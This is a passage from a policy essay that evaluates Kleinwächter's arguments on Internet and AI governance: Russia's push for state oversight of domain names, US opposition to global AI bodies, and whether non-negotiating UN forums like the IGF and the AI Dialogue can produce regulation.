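Russia disagrees with Kleinwächter mainly about the Internet's critical resources, which include domain names, IP addresses and the root, or central directory, of the domain name system. ICANN, a private body under Californian law, coordinates these resources. Russia wants states to oversee their management.

In a joint statement in February 2022, Russia and China called for equal rights in governing the Internet, a larger role for the ITU, and respect for each state's right to regulate its "national segment" of the network. There is a serious argument for their position, because a modern economy depends on Internet domains and addresses, yet no treaty guarantees a country its own. Weeks after the statement, following Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN refused because it considered neutrality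 part of its job. Supporters of the present system can cite the refusal as proof that it works, though a Russian diplomat could answer that a private organisation in California should never have had the power to decide.

Russia had pressed its demand a decade earlier at the ITU's conference in Dubai in December 2012. Governments met there to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on traffic between national telephone and telegraph networks. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several other states proposed to extend the treaty to the Internet and to give governments equal rights to manage its names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal when it met strong resistance, but governments attached a non-binding resolution to the treaty that invited states to discuss Internet policy in the ITU. The revised treaty was signed by 89 countries, while the United States and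 most European countries refused.

After Dubai, Kleinwächter asked whether this resolution was harmless or a Trojan horse. It was not binding, and its statement that all governments should have an equal role in Internet governance came from the Tunis Agenda. But governments often build on earlier resolutions, so they could later cite a harmless sentence as evidence that the Internet belongs in the ITU. The warning was useful, but by the summer of 2026 the ITU still had no authority over domain names and addresses.

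Russia, however, told an ITU working group that it would again raise state oversight of critical resources at the organisation's plenipotentiary conference, scheduled for November 2026 in Doha. The agenda also included ideas for another attempt to extend the 1988 regulations to the Internet. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the existing model, objected in August. It wanted governments to leave the ITU's mandate unchanged and let each group contribute according to its expertise.

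Kleinwächter cites the recovery of AFRINIC, the registry that hands out IP addresses in Africa, as an answer to Russia. A dispute with a Hong Kong businessman over address blocks led to a series of lawsuits and, in 2024, to the dissolution of AFRINIC's board. Calls for state oversight grew. AFRINIC has since elected a new board, which appointed a chief executive in August 2026. Kleinwächter concludes that the community can manage such crises "without external interference".

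His own account contradicts those words, because he reports that the African Union and the government of Mauritius, whose law applies to AFRINIC, both intervened in the court proceedings. The case weakens Russia's argument by showing that a registry can recover without permanent intergovernmental control. But it also suggests that self-government on the Internet still needs courts, and sometimes governments, when it breaks down.

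### Enhanced cooperation

Kleinwächter relies on the Tunis Agenda's definition, but governments that want more control can quote other parts of the document. In it, heads of state called policy authority over Internet-related public issues "the sovereign right of States". They also recognised the need for governments to develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders", which Kleinwächter says is not enough.

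These passages make his reading of the definition harder to defend. They fit better with the narrower reading, in which each group decides in its own role and public policy is the role of governments. But they don't fully support Russia's position either. The promise of "enhanced cooperation" was meant to let governments deal with international Internet policy on an equal footing, but heads of state excluded day-to-day technical matters that don't affect that policy. The remaining dispute is over which technical decisions do affect it, and a government that wants oversight can argue that almost any of them do.

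Two UN working groups tried to settle what enhanced cooperation meant, but finished in 2014 and 2018 without agreed recommendations. Kleinwächter reports that several governments repeatedly used these talks to ask for a separate government track in the IGF, always without success. The concern is that such a track could gradually turn the forum into an intergovernmental organisation with a mandate to negotiate. In May 2026 the IGF's secretariat published an expert group's recommendation to build a "Government Dialogue" out of the forum's existing ministerial sessions instead.

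Supporters of a government track could cite Kleinwächter's own complaint about the gap between discussions in the IGF and decisions elsewhere. If governments could negotiate at the forum, the gap would shrink, because they would at least make decisions near the people who had discussed them. Kleinwächter's fear that the other groups might be excluded is reasonable, since they were excluded at the end of the WSIS+20 talks, but keeping negotiations out of the IGF has not made them more open anywhere else.

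A similar argument has begun over UNGIS, the network of UN agencies that coordinates the follow-up to WSIS. The ITU leads its secretariat. Critics think a stronger UNGIS would strengthen governments, because its members are intergovernmental bodies. A proposal to give it a multistakeholder advisory group failed in December 2025. In May 2026, prompted by the ITU, UNGIS decided to create a consultation group of 15 to 20 people from all stakeholder groups. The ITU is evidently willing to hear from outsiders, though again only in a consultative role.

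Russia has proposed much less of its own on AI. President Putin spoke in favour of WAICO in May 2026, and Russia also supports the UN's AI process. It joined China and seven other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, in a declaration on closer cooperation on AI, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. India belongs to the group but is not named among the countries issuing the declaration. Kleinwächter thinks Russia is more interested in building AI that does not depend on the West, above all for its military. Putin told a new government commission in May that Russia's sovereignty, and "without exaggeration, its very existence", depended on keeping pace with the changes such technologies bring. A government that thinks this way will want equal rights in any international body and will be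 reluctant to accept limits from it.

### Why the United States opposes both models

In the dispute over the Internet, the United States was usually on Kleinwächter's side. It refused to sign the treaty in Dubai, and it handed its oversight of ICANN to ICANN's own community instead of to governments. On AI, it rejects the Chinese approach but also offers little support for Kleinwächter's.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's technology office, told the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States rejected global governance of AI. He argued that AI would not lead to a better future under bureaucracies and centralised control. The US government signed the summit's final declaration, which Kleinwächter describes as very general, but made no specific commitments. It also rejects the UN's AI Dialogue.

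Kleinwächter goes a little too far when he describes the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 as hostile to governance of any kind. The administration objects to global authority over AI but is quite willing to shape standards. In the plan, the White House complains about burdensome rules, vague codes of conduct and Chinese influence on standards for surveillance. It names ICANN, as well as the UN and the ITU, among the international bodies that have proposed frameworks for AI. But it wants American diplomats to use their position in such bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

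The best support for this position comes from the school that considers AI a new phenomenon, to which Kleinwächter does not belong. Two networks cannot use the same Internet address without confusion, so someone has to coordinate addresses worldwide. AI has no such resource, because its essential ingredients are data and algorithms, and two companies can train models without a common register. If nothing needs coordinating, a global body would mostly add control, and the countries that lead in AI would have the most to lose from it.

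This is a good argument against copying ICANN, and Kleinwächter has more or less accepted it, but it doesn't address his argument from risk. People need common rules for some dangers even where they share no resource, for example when a product made in one country can harm everyone else. If AI could escape human control, as he fears, it would matter little that the company responsible had never needed anyone to assign it an address.

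Washington probably opposes both models because each would give outsiders influence over American companies. In a multilateral body, other governments could outvote the United States, or at least make its companies' work a subject of negotiation with China and Russia. A multistakeholder process avoids a vote among states but still gives foreign governments, activists and competitors a say. The United States accepted this for the Internet because it helped to prevent intergovernmental control. No comparable control over AI exists yet, so the administration sees little to gain from such a process.

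The United States prefers to choose its partners, and Pax Silica shows that it accepts cooperation among governments when it can. This American-led group, which now has 25 member states, cooperates on the supply chains behind AI. Some commentators see WAICO as China's response to it. Kleinwächter dates Pax Silica to 2024, but the United States launched it in December 2025, five months after China had proposed WAICO. Pax Silica may therefore have hastened WAICO's founding, but it cannot be why China proposed it.

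This is close to the unilateralism Kleinwächter criticised in 2018. He prefers the UN because AI is a universal problem. An American official could reply that the UN also includes the countries whose use of AI most worries the US government. His only good answer to that is that leaving those countries out will not stop them from building AI.

Many people in the American AI industry want a different policy from their government. In July 2026, 1,384 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, warned that AI could develop faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. Kleinwächter had already noticed more nuanced positions in the United States that spring, and pointed to an executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed in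 June. But that order concerns domestic policy and does not commit the country to anything abroad.

The talks with China in the autumn of 2026 went further. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

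Kleinwächter has been asking for human control of weapons, so he would presumably welcome the substance. The procedure is further from his ideas than WAICO's, since only two governments took part, without the other 191 UN members or anyone outside government. Trump had said earlier that month that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). The administration is more willing to discuss limits with its main rival than it was in February, but it has not accepted a global body to set them. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

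## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

### Is AI enough like the Internet?

Much like Kleinwächter, Charles Mok wants people outside governments and large companies to have a share of power over AI, but he doubts that the Internet is a good model for achieving this. Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, is a trustee of the Internet Society and a member of ICANN's nominating committee, so he is hardly hostile to the institutions Kleinwächter admires. His CircleID article, *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, responds to another writer, Chris McElroy, but most of his reasons also apply to Kleinwächter's comparison.

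AI has no shared resource like domain names, and Mok's essay suggests that this also affects how AI governance can be funded. Domain names had to be unique, so people had to register and pay for them. The fees gave ICANN a steady income, which it could spend on open meetings and on helping newcomers take part. Nothing about data or models produces such a fee.

The timing was also lucky, because the US government wanted to give up the administration of names and addresses, and the engineers who had built the network were there to design new institutions. Kleinwächter acknowledges that AI is different, writing in DENIC that governments largely ignored the Internet in the 1990s, whereas more and more of them now deal with AI and mostly favour regulating it. The Internet's engineers could take on a role that governments had left open, but anyone who wants a share of power over AI has to get it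 from governments and companies that already hold it.

Mok also points out that people once wanted "one world, one Internet", but nobody sane wants one AI for the whole world. Most countries would see a national Internet as a step towards fragmentation, yet they welcome national AI to protect their languages and cultures.

Kleinwächter replies that AI would not exist without the Internet, so the principles for governing the Internet still apply, although they need further development. This argument is weak because AI also depends on electricity, and nobody proposes to govern AI like a power grid.

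Vint Cerf, who works for Google, gave a better reply at the IGF in Norway in June 2025. He does not think the Internet and AI are alike. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), the session's co-chair Luca Belli quoted Cerf's remark from the year before that they were "two different beasts". But Cerf described one part of AI that needs coordination. AI agents carry out tasks for their users and increasingly deal with one another. If agents understand a request differently, errors build up as it passes from one agent to the next. Engineers are developing two standards to prevent this, one for exchanges between agents (A2A) and one that gives agents a shared context (MCP).

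These standards are the closest thing AI has to the Internet's protocols, and they support the comparison better than Kleinwächter's own argument does, but only to a limited extent, because two agents can understand each other perfectly and still do something harmful. In the same session, Roxana Radu observed that big AI companies tend to write their own standards and share them through their software interfaces instead of negotiating them globally. So companies could follow the Internet's example when writing agent standards, but AI companies have not shown much interest in doing so.

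Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's Internet steering committee, made a more careful comparison by checking whether the committee's ten Internet principles apply to AI. She thought that freedom, human rights, collaborative governance, universal access, diversity and interoperability carry over. She thought net neutrality, under which networks treat all traffic alike, does not, because AI is not neutral. The principle that the network is not to blame for its users' actions also does not carry over, because with AI somebody has to work out who is responsible. She also found that the list lacks transparency and explainability. The Internet's engineers developed its protocols openly, so nobody had to demand an explanation of how they worked.

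Most of the principles that carry over are uncontroversial. Those that don't carry over, or that Mielli had to add, concern liability and what developers must disclose, which are much of what an AI law has to settle. Kleinwächter is probably right that governments and others need not start again on general values, but they will need new answers to these harder questions.

William Drake, who edited the volume containing Kleinwächter's chapter on the Tunis definition, doubted that anyone could simply assume a "functional demand" for international AI governance. He suggested listing which properties of the Internet apply to which uses of AI. Such a list would do more to settle the question than arguing about whether AI descends from the Internet, provided that it also showed where companies or states fail without a common rule. Agent standards would probably meet that condition, but most chatbots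 would not unless they posed a danger across borders. The early Internet offers little guidance on such dangers.

### Whom do open forums represent?

Critics of multistakeholder governance argue that a forum open to everyone mostly serves those who have the resources to use it. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab write in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that putting officials, executives and civil society in one room does not remove the differences in power between them.

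Participation in the AI summits has widened slowly. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, found rich-country governments and technology companies over-represented at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. More of civil society came to Paris in 2025, but mainly from America and Europe. They considered the audience in New Delhi in 2026 more representative of the world. Kleinwächter, however, reported in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026) that 35,000 experts from more than 100 countries attended but that civil society was sparse. These judgements can both be correct, because people can come from all over the world and still be mainly officials and company representatives.

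The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission leaves out civil society altogether. Its chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff. According to DENIC, the commission follows on from an ITU and UNESCO broadband commission and aims to help bridge digital divides, which makes the omission harder to justify. Kleinwächter's criticism is fair, but the Tunis definition sets no rule for how many seats each group should have.

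A working group of the IGF's advisory group has proposed such a rule for its own membership. Governments would hold at most 40 percent of the seats, and civil society, business and the technical community 20 percent each. Such a quota would have kept the ITU from leaving civil society out. But it would not ensure balance within each group, since a large Western organisation could take a civil society seat. Members would also be unpaid and only sometimes have their travel costs covered, which favours people whose employers can spare them.

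The dispute over ICANN is about whether outsiders can hold an institution to account once they take part in it. McElroy had suggested that civil society was often decorative in Internet governance, and Mok disagreed. A critic replied to Mok on CircleID in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. The IRP is ICANN's Independent Review Process, in which outside panels judge whether ICANN has broken its own rules. The critic saw structural failures in more than a dozen of these disputes and warned policymakers against using ICANN as a blueprint for governing AI.

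Mok replied in a comment below his essay that he had never proposed ICANN as a model. He admitted that civil society's participation there was far from perfect, and that on his most cynical days he did not entirely object to the word "decorative". But he wrote that ICANN, unlike AI governance, had included civil society from the beginning.

The number of disputes is weak evidence either way, because an institution that nobody could challenge would have none. How often ICANN lost and what it changed afterwards would be more useful evidence. Even a sound review process may protect some participants much better than others, because a company that wants a valuable domain can probably afford to bring a case, while a small campaign group probably cannot.

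The preparations for the AI Dialogue give more direct evidence of who uses an open process. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society submitted more than any other group. This counts against the charge that Western groups and companies always dominate open processes. Speaking time was much scarcer, and only 50 of the people who asked to speak at the April consultation were able to, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in April 2026* (2026).

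In Geneva, governments and other groups also took part on slightly different terms. López and Tammsaar (2026), in *Co-chairs' letter*, told governments to register through the UN's system for delegates and everyone else to use an online form. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes a programme with segments for governments and exchanges among all groups. The separation was not strict, since Chima (2026), in *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, spoke for a civil society network in the high-level governmental segment. But Pielemeier and colleagues note that organisations proposing side events learned only shortly beforehand whether they had a place. Late notice inconveniences a large company, but it may prevent a small group from another continent from attending. Some foundations and civil society projects helped with travel costs.

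Kleinwächter can respond to the concern that open forums favour the well-funded by pointing to the São Paulo guidelines, which require organisers to explain what they did with each contribution. A stronger reply, which he has not developed, is that companies would have access to governments anyway, and that closed meetings favour the well-funded more than open forums. The guests at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026 included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, as he reports in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* (2026). Few campaign groups can expect such an invitation.

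Governments can also stop civil society from meeting on its own. Zambia's government cancelled RightsCon, the world's largest civil society conference on the Internet, shortly before it was due to open in Lusaka in May 2026. The government objected to speakers from Taiwan, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in May 2026* (2026). A UN forum is harder for one government to cancel, which is another reason for civil society to want a place there.

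Submissions show who took part, but not who had influence. The IGF's own network on AI, PNAI (2026), asked that developing countries be able to shape priorities and contribute to decisions, as well as be represented. Finding out whether they can would require tracing particular proposals from each group into the results, because a matching theme is not enough evidence. In Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026), for example, a coalition of digital rights groups asked for an agenda based on human rights law. Human rights did appear in the Dialogue's summary, but the co-chairs had already made them one of their four themes.

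### Can a forum that does not negotiate supply regulation?

Kleinwächter wants AI to be steered and restrained, but neither of the UN forums he supports, the IGF and the AI Dialogue, can force companies to accept controls. In May 2026, the IGF's expert group called for more useful results while keeping the forum's "non-negotiating nature". Joanna Kulesza, a law professor, argues in CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) that becoming permanent has not given the IGF authority. Governments increasingly make rules for the Internet through security, trade and criminal law, where they can act faster and enforce the results. The AI Dialogue has no mandate for binding decisions either, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026).

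The AI Panel was meant to give this discussion a common basis in evidence. Minkara (2026) writes that the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and that its members come from academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and he recommended 40. Members from outside government therefore sit on the panel as individuals whom their groups did not choose.

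In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. These figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Kleinwächter wrongly gives 146 votes in favour. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian member's links to a state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

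The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its 50 pages cover subjects from health and the economy to human rights and child protection. It also describes a problem with basing rules on evidence, which may arrive too late to act on. A yearly report followed by a yearly discussion is a slow way to deal with that problem.

The first AI Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Its main result is the co-chairs' summary, which lists four areas of emerging agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out: AI has great promise if people weigh its risks; poorer countries need computing power, data and skills; human rights, and children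 in particular, need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The last of these is almost exactly what Kleinwächter told the consultation in April. He can fairly count it as support, though the summary records two ambassadors' observations, not a text the participants adopted. In that respect it is weaker than the 2014 NETmundial statement, which was at least drafted jointly.

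Accounts of the meeting also differ on how far it dealt with the hardest subjects. Kleinwächter reports a key demand that humans keep the final decision in critical areas, including military uses of AI. Aneja and Gupta found AI in warfare and domestic surveillance largely missing. Some speakers may well have demanded human control without the meeting discussing weapons in depth. Aneja and Gupta's main complaint is that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms. They want the Dialogue to set out enforceable limits and duties to disclose information instead of collecting the same concerns again.

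Some participants did not want it to go that far. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, asked for voluntary international standards led by industry. The EU, in its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, defined success as clarity about the opportunities and challenges and a willingness to keep working together. Pielemeier and colleagues count the fact that WSIS never pursued a global treaty among its strengths, but they also criticise its lack of tangible results. That lack probably follows from the choice not to pursue a treaty.

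Kleinwächter's best reply is that forums can produce principles which governments later turn into law. For example, ministers adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019 without legal force, and Kleinwächter writes in DENIC that they played a key role in the drafting of both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments adopted both in 2024, and the convention was the first international treaty on AI. But the OECD is itself an organisation of governments, and many of those that agreed to its principles also had the power to pass the laws. The example shows that non-binding principles can lead to binding rules within about five years, but not that companies or civil society did much to shape those rules.

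The EU has applied its AI Act in stages. The Act's transparency rules require chatbots to tell people that they are not human and deepfakes to carry a label. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been responsible for enforcing companies' compliance, with help from national authorities. The 27 member states make up the governing board, and outside experts advise it, including a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is a workable way to combine regulation with other groups' expertise, but Kleinwächter wants those groups to share in the decisions, and here they only advise.

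Voluntary rules have done less well. The G7's Hiroshima process asks AI developers to report on how they follow eleven guidelines, and the reports have been useful. But Kleinwächter, citing a Brookings Institution analysis, writes that not all relevant developers feel obliged to take part. A company can decline to report if it expects its answers to embarrass it.

A UN working group on data governance is a harder test of joint drafting. It has to recommend principles for matters such as the flow of data across borders. With 27 members from governments and 27 from outside them, it is much closer than the AI Dialogue to the mixed drafting team Kleinwächter proposed in 2014. When it met in June 2026, with a final draft due at the end of August, its members were still far from a consensus. The equal numbers had clearly not made agreement easy, but slow progress doesn't mean the group has failed,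 and governments alone often do no better.

If the group agrees on recommendations and governments then put them into law, Kleinwächter will have a much better example than the OECD. The AI Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and that autumn the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and decide how both AI bodies should continue. The Assembly could, for instance, require governments to answer the Dialogue's proposals without giving the Dialogue power to negotiate. For now, the IGF, the AI Dialogue and WAICO compare as follows.

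| | Who may speak | Who decides | Do the results bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGF | Governments, companies, civil society and the technical community | Nobody negotiates or votes on policy; an advisory group from all groups plans the meeting | No |
| AI Dialogue | Governments and other groups, which sign up separately | Nobody adopts rules; two ambassadors write the summary as co-chairs | No |
| WAICO | Member governments; the treaty gives non-state groups no role | Member governments | The treaty binds states that ratify it, but the planned work is mostly cooperation and training |
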